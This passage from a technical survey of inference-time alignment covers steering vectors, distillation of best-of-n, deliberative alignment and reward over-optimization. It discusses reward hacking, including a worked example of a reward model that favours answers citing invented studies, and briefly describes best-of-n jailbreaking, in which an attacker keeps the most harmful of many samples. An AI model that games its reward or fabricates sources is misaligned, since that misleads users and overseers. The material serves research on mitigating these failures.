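k is constant, and a rises from 0 towards 1 as the first response's score falls, so a worse first response leads to a stronger push in the direction of the instruction. Across eight models, the method's win rate against the unmodified model exceeded its loss rate by an average of 64.4 percentage points for helpfulness, 30 for honesty and 11.5 for harmlessness. GPT-4.1 both set the strength and judged these comparisons, which may favour the method. Although the instruction is fixed, this is a per-query method because each query needs an extra response and evaluation.

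### A search collapsed into one vector

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) explicitly describes steering as amortized optimization and trains a small network to predict the best steering direction for each input from the model's activations. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces a per-query search with a single vector.

LatentSeek searches for an answer to each problem by adjusting the model's hidden activations through repeated gradient steps. To replace this search, Egbuna and colleagues generated answers to 1,500 mathematics problems and computed a vector by subtracting the average activation in incorrect answers from the average in correct ones. At run time, the system compares each token's activation with this vector and adds a multiple of the vector when their directions differ enough, which happened on about 30% of tokens.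 The comparison and addition take very little computation. On free-form MATH-500 problems with Qwen-2.5-7B, the method averaged 5.2 seconds per problem, compared with 47.0 for LatentSeek.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen solved on two benchmarks when it answered in free form and when it answered in JSON, a strict data format.

| Test | Ordinary reasoning | LatentSeek | Amortized vector, best strength | Amortized vector, strength zero |
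|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, free-form | 76.0 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 3.5 | 56.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K, free-form | 91.0 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 66.0 | 85.8 | 70.4 | 23.0 |

At strength zero, the system adds nothing to the activations, so its accuracy should match that of ordinary reasoning, but it differs by at least 15 points in every row. Egbuna and colleagues note that the zero-strength runs still used the offline training data, which suggests that more than the vector differed between conditions. The large gains on MATH-500 therefore cannot be attributed to steering. With free-form answers, the search was no better than ordinary reasoning, so there was no benefit to amortize. On GSM8K with JSON answers, the search did help, but the vector recovered only about a fifth of its gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method solved 44.8% of free-form MATH-500 problems,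 compared with 52.0% for ordinary reasoning.

### Prompting, steering and training compared

*AxBench* compares how well the approaches get Gemma-2 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. It uses 500 concepts. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

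*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The first column of figures below gives the average *AxBench* score from Wu and colleagues. The other columns come from Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model. They show changes from the unsteered model, except the last, which gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

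| Method | *AxBench* score | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Gated vectors at every layer | – | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.239 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

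LoRA trains small matrices alongside the original weights. The gated vectors, from Heyman and Vandeputte, had beaten prompting on *AxBench* by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. With the wider set of measures, Yang and colleagues found no activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects.

Sparse-autoencoder features did poorly in *AxBench*, averaging 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought their performance close to LoRA's by using human-tagged data to choose and label the features, but the features still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that the comparison favours prompts, because developers had already trained the models' weights to follow instructions.

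The fine-tuning results are weak evidence about a full alignment run, since LoRA used only 72 training texts per concept. Mentioning a bridge is also a poor proxy for refusing a dangerous request. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, prompting did well on sentiment and politeness, but steering gave stronger control over safety and over an answer format that ran counter to the model's default behavior.

A developer can also combine a prompt with an activation vector. Adding a gated vector to the prompt raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance with format instructions from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no change in coherence.

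### Using a vector to keep a trait out of the weights

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate the difference-of-means method for character traits. From a description of a trait, the pipeline generates questions, along with instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. It samples the model's responses, uses a judge to discard those that don't fit their instruction, and takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. As Lambert explains, developers can use the resulting vector to monitor a trait or to suppress one that fine-tuning has introduced by accident.

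Developers can also apply the vector during fine-tuning to keep the weights from learning an unwanted trait. This method, called preventative steering, pushes the model towards the trait while it trains. For example, the training data might normally shift the activations by 3 units towards sycophancy. If the vector already supplies those 3 units, the weights can fit the data without learning the shift, and removing the vector after training also removes the sycophancy. If the vector supplies only 2 units, the weights still have 1 to learn, and if it supplies 4, training pushes them to learn a shift of 1 unit in the opposite direction.

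Real networks won't divide the work this neatly, but the method has a practical advantage over suppressing the trait afterwards because the developer steers only during training and the deployed model runs with unmodified activations. The developer still has to anticipate the trait, since a vector for sycophancy won't prevent the model from learning a different trait that nobody thought to describe.

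## Training search into the weights, and searching from a trained start

Best-of-n uses about n times as much compute per query as a plain response. A developer can avoid this extra compute by running the search during training and teaching the model to produce the winning responses directly. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a prompted model or a procedure that uses more compute. Egbuna and colleagues tried to compress a search into one steering vector, but a network's weights can hold much more information. A developer can also keep some of the search at query time and start it from a trained model, much as semi-amortized VAEs refine an encoder's first guess.

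### Distilling best-of-n

The simplest way to distill best-of-n is the rejection sampling that Lambert describes, which fine-tunes the model on the winners. Newer methods try to match the whole distribution of best-of-n's responses. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, showed that this distribution has a familiar form. By the earlier approximation, it is n·F(y)^(n−1)·π_ref(y|x), with F(y) the response's rank from 0 to 1. Because F^(n−1) equals exp((n−1)·log F), this is the target distribution π* with

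reward = log F(y) and β = 1/(n−1)

Distilling best-of-n is therefore ordinary KL-regularized training that rewards a response for its rank instead of its score. Because the reward is the logarithm of this rank, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving it from the median to the top, so the training mostly removes bad responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make reward hacking less likely.

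A developer also has to choose the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes KL(π_n‖π), which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to any response that best-of-n might return. A network that cannot match the target exactly spreads its probability too widely and keeps some mediocre responses. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_n), penalizes the policy for giving responses that best-of-n would rarely return. It removes mediocre responses more thoroughly but may also remove some kinds of good response.

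BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two divergences. In a test on news summaries with n = 8, weighting them equally reduced both and raised the rank of the policy's responses about as much as minimizing the reverse divergence alone. Training only on winners raised the rank less.

Finding each winner takes n draws, so training takes a lot of compute when n is large. Sessa and colleagues reduce the compute by training in rounds. The better of two best-of-2 responses is the best of four, so a policy that has learned best-of-2 can start another round, and ten rounds would reach best-of-1,024. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws only three responses per prompt, one from the policy and two from an anchor, which is a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. J-BOND fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response. It also gives the policy's own response a reward of −log 16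 if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. A response of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, the logarithm of its rank of one half.

Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models. On Gemma 7B, it achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with any of four penalty strengths. But the reward keeps rising as the rounds continue, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually causes over-optimization.

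Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only the reverse divergence and minimize it with PPO. Before training, they estimate F for each prompt by drawing responses from the reference policy and counting how many score lower. For all 5,000 prompts, 250 draws gave statistically the same estimates as 600. Using 32 draws took ten minutes on one chip and still gave competitive results. The estimates do not depend on n, so a developer can raise n without drawing more responses.

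In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and compared methods by the reward they achieved at each distance from the reference policy. Their method produced half of the trained policies that no other trained policy beat on both measures. Fine-tuning on the best-of-n winners alone gave a poor trade-off. Actual best-of-n did better than every trained policy, both here and in another experiment, where they distilled best-of-100 into a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. For one post, a separate, larger reward model scored the starting model's summary at 3.1, PPO's at 4.6, the distilled policy's at 6.8 and the best of 100 at 9.2.

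BoNBoN, a third method, fine-tunes the policy on the best of n responses and also trains it to match the gap between the best and worst responses under exact best-of-n. That gap, measured in the logarithm of π_n/π_ref, averages (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or 5.5 nats when n = 4. In Amini and colleagues' film-review test, BoNBoN accounted for only 4% to 7% of the frontier.

Results on code are also mixed. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, trained five code-writing models with DPO and BoNBoN. When they started from instruction-tuned models, performance across the two methods combined improved in 51% of cases on tests of whether the code worked and in 53% on qualities such as readability. DeepSeek models did better with BoNBoN and Llama with DPO, so a developer would have to test which method suits a given model.

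### Learning from a model's own likelihoods

The search does not need a separate reward model. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) used the probability that a model assigns to its own response as the reward, and called the resulting training sharpening. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses and kept the complete response with the highest probability under the model, then fine-tuned the model on the kept responses using LoRA. They compared the result with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and can miss the most likely complete response.

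| Model | Test | Relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical reasoning) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

The gains are relative, so a 19.2% gain would take a model from 40% of problems correct to about 48%. They are also somewhat overstated, because Huang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run. The trained Phi model still did not fully match the accuracy of picking the most likely of 50 responses at run time. Accuracy from that search mostly levelled off after 10 or 20 responses, so a developer who could generate 10 responses per query would get much of the benefit without any training.

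Likelihood is a crude reward. Correct answers tended to have higher likelihood than incorrect ones, but the relationship was weaker on GSM8K, where training brought the smallest gain. With some models, selecting from more responses lowered accuracy, partly because short responses have higher likelihood but leave out reasoning that would have helped the model. For alignment, the larger concern is that sharpening reinforces responses to which a model already assigns high likelihood, including harmful ones.

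Training of this kind also needs good responses to be common enough to find. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the starting model gives its own likeliest response. The same coverage problem limits best-of-n. Varying the number of samples by prompt helps. If the likeliest response so far has a probability of 10%, any likelier one would almost certainly have appeared within about 30 samples, so the system can stop there and use the remaining samples on harder prompts.

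Even perfect training may leave an approximation gap, which occurs when the network cannot represent the desired result. The same paper gives a small example in which each response has two tokens and every setting of the network's weights gives A and B the same probability as first tokens. After A, a thousand second tokens are equally likely, while after B one token is nearly certain. The most likely response then starts with B, but no setting of the weights can raise its probability above 50%. A search at run time would find it within a few draws. The example uses a very simple model, and a large transformer would rarely be unable to tell two first tokens apart, but the same problem could occur with distinctions that are harder to compute.

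### Distilling a prompt

Distillation can also turn a system prompt into weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this method, context distillation, to avoid the running costs of a prompt. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) describes the original prompt as fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaved as the developers wanted. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees this prompt c before each user message x. Another copy, the student, sees only x, and training minimizes

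KL( p_teacher(y|c,x) ‖ p_student(y|x) )

Context distillation teaches the student how the teacher responds to other messages after reading the prompt. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt's fourteen conversations would instead make the model expect more text like them, including their topics and wording. Much of context distillation's advantage over this fine-tuning disappeared when developers added a short prompt at run time.

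*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the method to detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In one case, the teacher writes out the steps of an addition before answering, and the student learns to give the sum without writing out the steps. Distilling eight examples of turning questions into database queries beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples by 9%. Performance kept improving as the researchers distilled more examples than would fit in the context window.

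A student that learns only from the teacher's responses may do badly after its own mistakes, because it was never trained to continue from them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having the student write the responses without the prompt. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities at each position towards those of the teacher, which sees the prompt. This minimizes the reverse divergence, as variational best-of-n does, and so carries a similar risk of losing some of the teacher's variety.

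Each new prompt requires another training run, which is impractical for a developer who changes instructions daily. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a network to turn a context directly into adapter weights, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) replaces the separate optimization for each context with one learned mapping. Both amortize distillation. The student's weights already have to serve every query under a given prompt. The mapping also has to serve every prompt, so it can add its own amortization gap.

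### How much of a search survives distillation

Image generators offer a clearer measurement than the language experiments. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and the choice of noise affects how well the picture matches the user's description. ReNO, a search method, scores a picture with reward models, adjusts the starting noise by gradient steps, and repeats this for each request. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a small network f to predict a good adjustment in one pass, while leaving the generator g unchanged. For starting noise z, training minimizes

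½·‖f(z)‖² − r( g(z + f(z)) )

The first term keeps the new noise close to ordinary noise, and it approximates a KL penalty when small changes in z produce only small changes in f. The second term is the reward of the resulting picture. The target is again a reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward).

The team trained on about 70,000 descriptions and tested on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colors and positions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell also gives the time per image.

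| Generator | Unmodified | Trained network | Search for each image | Share of the search's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.63 (20 s) | 57% |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.81 (30 s) | 45% |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | 0.76 (40 s) | 50% |

The trained network kept roughly half of the gain in about a fiftieth of the time or less. The share of the gain is approximate because the scores have only two decimals. The rest was lost because training was incomplete, the network was small, and one network was shared across descriptions.

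The result also depends on which part is trained. When Eyring and colleagues fine-tuned SANA-Sprint itself on the same rewards, its score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 with one generation step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four. The fine-tuned model raised its reward by moving away from realistic pictures, which the penalty on the noise had prevented. These proportions may not carry over to text, because noise is continuous and the search can follow the gradient of the reward, whereas a language model must choose among discrete tokens.

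*Aligning Few-Step Generative Model via Amortizing Sample-Based Variational Inference* distills a different search, in which a group of samples moves step by step towards the reweighted distribution. The generator learns to produce samples where these moves would take them. The method needs only samples from the generator, not their probabilities. It outperformed the usual alternatives on robot manipulation tasks.

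### Searching from a trained model

Distillation loses part of the gain from search, so a developer may want to train the model and then also search at each query. If a policy imitated best-of-16 perfectly, drawing four responses from it and returning the best would be equivalent to best-of-64 from the reference policy, because each of the four would already be the best of 16. The system would generate 4 responses per query instead of 64.

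Huang and colleagues give a bound that explains the saving more generally. If a policy gives a good response with probability p, then the chance that log(1/q)/p draws include no good response is below q. To keep that chance below 5%, 300 draws are enough when p is 1%, and 15 are enough when p is 20%. The selection step must still pick the good response from the draws.

Training can also make a search harder. It raises p on average over the training prompts but may lower it on some, as it did for the harmless request in the earlier two-prompt example. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same guarantee needs 3,000 draws. If a policy has lost some kinds of good response in training, sampling from it is unlikely to find them.

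A search from a trained policy changes the target too. Suppose training has reached π* exactly, and the system then draws from that policy and selects with weights proportional to exp(r/β), as soft best-of-n does. With many draws, the result approaches

π*(y|x)·exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(2r/β)

which is the target distribution for a β half as large. The reward has counted twice. In the earlier example of curt and courteous answers, training with β = 0.5 makes the model courteous 45% of the time, and this second selection raises the figure to 86%. To keep the original target, the system would have to multiply each weight by π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x), where π_θ is the trained policy. The weights would then all be equal for a perfectly trained policy, and the search would change nothing.

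A semi-amortized VAE avoids this problem because its encoder and its refinement steps raise the same bound for the same image, so further steps add nothing once refinement reaches the best answer. But best-of-n on top of a trained policy keeps pushing towards higher reward however good the first guess was, so a developer who combines training with best-of-n should weaken one of them.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues, in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, let a user choose the strength of alignment at run time without any search. They add one small trained layer in front of a model, run the model both with and without it, and blend the two sets of token scores:

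λ·(scores with the layer) + (1 − λ)·(scores without it)

This approximates a policy trained with β/λ, so setting λ to 2 roughly doubles the weight of the reward. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.4% at λ = 1 to 34.3% at λ = 2, compared with 26.2% for full DPO training. But Qwen2.5-7B's second replies in a conversation got worse, scoring 7.01 out of 10 with the layer off, 6.70 at λ = 1 and 5.58 at λ = 2. The method also slows generation, because each token has to pass through the model by two routes.

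### Training for the search to come

If a system will always run best-of-n, ordinary training optimizes the wrong objective, because it maximizes the average score of a single response instead of the expected score of the best of n. For example, suppose one policy's responses always earn 60 points, while another's earn 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Ordinary training favors the first policy, which averages 60 points per response against 50. If the system samples two responses and keeps the better one, the second policy averages 75 points and the first still averages 60.

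| Policy | One response | Best of four | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 or 0, equally likely | 50 | 94 | 6 |

The steady policy is better for a single response, and the erratic one is much better under best-of-4. A policy that always earned 100 would beat both, but a KL penalty may prevent training from producing it. The last column matters for best-of-n jailbreaking, in which an attacker requests many responses and uses the most harmful one. A developer worried about this attack needs a steady policy.

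*InfAlign* (2024) calls this a mismatch between training and use, and corrects it by changing the reward. It converts a response's reward to a win rate against the reference policy, transforms that win rate to suit the procedure used at each query, then trains with the usual KL-regularized objective. The resulting policies improved win rates by up to 3–8% when the evaluation included best-of-n sampling or best-of-n jailbreaking.

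The difference grows when users want different things. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, illustrate this with responses that lie on a line from 0 to 1. One group of users gives a response y the reward 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other gives it 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards produces a policy that always answers 0.5, which scores 0.75 with each group. Best-of-n cannot improve on that because all the candidates are identical. If the system will draw two responses and give each group the one it rewards more, the best policy spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. A single response from this policy scores 0.67 on average, but the better of two scores 0.83. With a larger n, the best policy concentrates its answers near the two ends.

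To train such policies, Takakura and colleagues modify GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. They replace each response's reward with an estimate of how much best-of-n's expected reward would rise if the policy gave that response slightly more often. In one test, some users wanted 50-token responses and others wanted 150-token ones. Standard GRPO trained Mistral 7B to write medium-length responses that suited neither group, while the modified version trained it to write both short and long ones.

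They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicting rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. With best-of-4 selection at run time, the new policies achieved better trade-offs between the two than standard policies did, as scored by larger reward models. Without selection, the new policies had no advantage.

Training a language model for best-of-n is the closest match to the semi-amortized VAE, whose encoder also learns to make guesses that refinement can improve. Both can fail without the second step, and a language model trained for best-of-n may give extreme answers when a user gets only one. A developer who releases the weights cannot ensure that users run the selection step. Gradient steps can move an encoder's guess to a better answer that the encoder never proposed, but best-of-n can only choose among complete responses. Training for best-of-n therefore has to supply variety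 as well as a good first guess.

### Rules in the weights, reasoning at the query

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, divides the work differently. The model learns the text of its safety rules and a habit of reasoning about them during training, then applies the rules to each query as it arrives. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the first stage of training:

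1. Label each training prompt with the safety category it belongs to.
2. Give a strong reasoning model the prompt and the rules for that category, and have it write out its reasoning and a response.
3. Fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the response together, with the rules removed from the prompt.

OpenAI's version trains the reasoning model on its own output and adds reinforcement learning. Later work has often used a strong model to teach a weaker one. The 2026 paper found that larger teachers behaved more safely on the training prompts.

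The fine-tuning stage is context distillation, except that the model keeps its reasoning steps. *Learning by Distilling Context* removed the intermediate steps along with the prompt when it taught a model to add. Deliberative alignment removes the rules but keeps the steps, so the model still does extra computation for each query. This may matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues note recent theoretical work showing that a network cannot in general compress long step-by-step computation into a single pass. Telling a harmless question about a weapon from a request for help building one may take several steps of reasoning that no amount of training could fit into the first token of a refusal.

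Rules that a model has memorized in training are hard to change. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) says deliberative alignment makes models more robust and removes the need to read a long specification with every query, but argues that fixed rules are a poor fit for applications whose requirements differ and change. Its method instead supplies short rules at run time and has the model reason about them. In the best-of-n version, the model writes several lines of reasoning, each leading to a candidate response, and the system returns the candidate with the highest reward. The aim is to maximize expected quality while keeping the expected safety risk below a set limit. A developer can combine the two approaches by training in the rules that apply everywhere and supplying the rest with the query.

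The success of this training does not establish that more reasoning makes a model follow its rules better, because the training changes both the model's knowledge of the rules and its reasoning. A direct test would hold the weights and the rules fixed and vary only the length of the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues did something similar for mathematics. They trained their added layer to produce short reasoning and then set λ below zero, which made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reason longer than normal. Accuracy on three benchmarks rose by nearly 4% on average. But mathematics problems have definite answers that more work can uncover, whereas a rule may be vague or the model may remember it wrongly, and longer reasoning could then lead to a confident mistake or a plausible argument for an exception.

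The habit also may not fully replace what the model learned before. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces unsafe behavior in the trained models back to the base model and uses this connection to improve safety at run time. Even a model with the rules in its weights may therefore need a further check on each query.

Reasoning about rules resembles guess-then-refine inference because in both, trained weights provide a starting point and further computation refines it for the case at hand. In a VAE, each refinement step follows the slope of a bound that the system can calculate, so a user can check whether the step helped, but a reasoning model has no such measure. It uses the same weights to recall the rule and to check whether the response complies with it, so an error in those weights can affect both.

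## When the reward model is wrong

Closeness to the target distribution π* is a good measure of a method only if the reward model's scores are right. If the reward model overrates some responses, π* gives them too much probability. A method that matches π* more closely then produces more of them, so closing the amortization gap can make a model's behavior worse.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized a policy against the smaller ones. The large model's score then served as the true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,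 the gain in true quality followed these curves, with a and b fitted separately for each method:

- Best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so two policies at the same divergence may have exploited the reward model to very different degrees. A training run can also continue well past the divergence that best-of-n reaches with any practical n.

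A small example shows the decline. A user asks whether a dietary supplement works. The reference policy gives a vague answer 89.9% of the time, an accurate one 10% of the time and one that cites invented studies 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, respectively. It correctly scores the accurate answer above the vague one, but makes a serious error by scoring the answer with invented studies highest.

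| Method | Vague | Accurate | Invented studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 18% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.1% | 94% | 6% |
| Best-of-256 | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| Target π*, β = 0.25 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The accuracy of best-of-n peaks at 95%, at about n = 44. Beyond that, extra draws mostly raise the chance that the rare bad answer appears.

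Suppose that a fine-tuned policy shares its weights across many prompts and has never learned that invented studies score well on this one. If it matches π* in every other respect, it gives the accurate answer 86% of the time and the vague one 14%. Its shortfall from the optimum, β·KL(π‖π*), is only 0.096 points of reward. Refitting the weights to this prompt would remove the shortfall but reduce the share of accurate answers from 86% to 58%.

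Because training shares what it learns across prompts, it can also spread an error. Suppose the reward model gives high scores, on many prompts, to responses that cite invented studies. If such a response has a probability of 0.1%, it turns up about 31 times in one pass over 31,000 prompts, the number used for InstructGPT. Each time, training makes citing invented studies more likely, on other prompts as well. With best-of-16, there is a 1.6% chance that the samples for any one query include such a response, and choosing it doesn't make it more likely on later queries.

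### A limit for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much quality an imperfect reward model must cost. Their analysis looks at one prompt and uses two quantities. The first is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy:

ε² = E_π_ref[ (r̂(x,y) − r_true(x,y))² ]

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and r_true is the true quality. In the supplement example, ε is only 0.063 because the two-point error affects one response in a thousand.

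The second quantity is coverage. To define it, choose a good policy μ to compare against, and average the ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's over the responses that μ gives:

C(μ) = E_μ[ μ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

A lower C means better coverage. If μ always gives one particular response, and the reference policy gives that response one time in 16, C is 16.

These two numbers set a limit. For any algorithm and any value C* of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case with reward error ε and a comparison policy with C(μ) ≤ C* in which the algorithm falls short of μ's true reward by at least

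¼·√(C*·ε²)

With C* = 16 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is ¼·4·0.1 = 0.1, or a tenth of the scale if true quality runs from 0 to 1. With C* = 100, it is 0.25. Halving the reward model's error halves the shortfall, but more computation does not reduce it.

The square root arises because a small average error can include a large error on a few responses. Suppose the good responses make up one sixteenth of what the reference policy produces, and the reward model is right about everything else. Its error on the good responses can then be as large as 0.4 while ε stays at 0.1, because 0.4²/16 = 0.1². An algorithm that uses only the reward model's scores can't distinguish quality from error when those responses score highly. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, because training on the same reward model adds no information about true quality.

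The result describes the worst case. A real reward model's errors may fall on responses that nobody would select anyway, and Huang and colleagues note that using mean squared error may make their bounds conservative. Mean squared error is also an average over the reference policy's responses, so a low ε in testing is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate on the unusual responses that a long search finds.

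### Why best-of-n gets worse

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the loss by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the sum is

C(μ)/n + √n·ε

The first term falls as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and it favors the responses with the highest scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected responses can then be as large as √n·ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.4 at n = 16 and 1, the full range of the reward, at n = 100.

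Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the best choice of n leaves a loss that shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the general limit shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large. Best-of-n does reach the better rate, up to logarithmic factors, if both the average and the *largest* ratio between μ and the reference policy are small, but they expect the largest ratio to be far higher than the average for language models.

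Increasing n makes the system search more thoroughly, but it also makes the system rely more heavily on the reward model. The right value of n depends on the prompt, and a developer can't find it from the reward model's scores alone, because they keep rising after quality has started to fall.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showed that this rise and fall is unavoidable for a broad class of per-query methods, including best-of-n. Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. This requires some evidence of true quality, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and developers have little such evidence for many questions about values.

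### Pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which for a policy π equals ½·(C(π) − 1). The penalty therefore grows with the same quantity that determines how much harm reward errors can do. The policy that maximizes the new objective is

π_ref(y|x)·max(0, (r̂(x,y) − λ)/β)

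where λ is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The weight on a response grows linearly with its score, whereas in π* it grows exponentially. To sample from this policy, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Set λ so that the weights of these responses average one.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
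4. Return the first response accepted. If none of n is, return one more draw.

In the supplement example with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.02. The vague answer gets a weight of zero, the accurate one 9.8 and the one with invented studies 19.8. Multiplying these weights by the reference policy's probabilities gives the accurate answer a probability of 98% and the one with invented studies 2%. Once n is large enough, raising it further only makes the sampler follow this distribution more exactly. By contrast, π* gives the accurate answer at most 63% of the time, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.25, exponential weighting gives the answer with invented studies 55 times the weight of the accurate one, which offsets much of its rarity.

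The new β still has to suit the problem. At β = 0.01, the invented studies rise to 11%. The ideal value depends on C and ε, and developers normally know neither. With the ideal value, the algorithm matches the general limit up to a constant factor, but the number of draws it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε. Best-of-n needs about 1/ε^(2/3) draws to reach its own, weaker guarantee. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.001 the algorithm needs 1,000 draws and best-of-n needs 100.

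Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic sampler on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using several reference policies and the OASST reward model. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, although the reward of its chosen answers kept rising. The pessimistic sampler's accuracy did not fall, and its reward stopped rising at a level set by β. The theory guarantees only a minimum quality, so a sampler that starts well above that minimum could still lose some accuracy as n increases.

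### Adjusting caution to the prompt

Caution has a cost when the reward model is good, because a cautious rule passes over some excellent answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount depends on how a prompt's scores are spread near the top. They rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and describe the upper end with a number κ:

probability of a score within u of the maximum ≈ u^(1/κ)

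When κ = 0.25 (a light tail), one response in 10,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum. Linear weights hardly favor these rare high scorers, so a method as aggressive as best-of-n is useful. When κ = 2 (a heavy tail), about a third of responses score that high. A gentle rule already obtains most of the available reward, and optimizing harder mainly increases exposure to the reward model's errors.

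Their method estimates κ from the scores of the responses it has drawn, using the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It then adjusts the penalty for that prompt. The penalties come from a family called Tsallis divergences, which runs from KL to χ², and the corresponding weights use the function

exp_α(z) = max(0, 1 + (α − 1)·z)^(1/(α−1))

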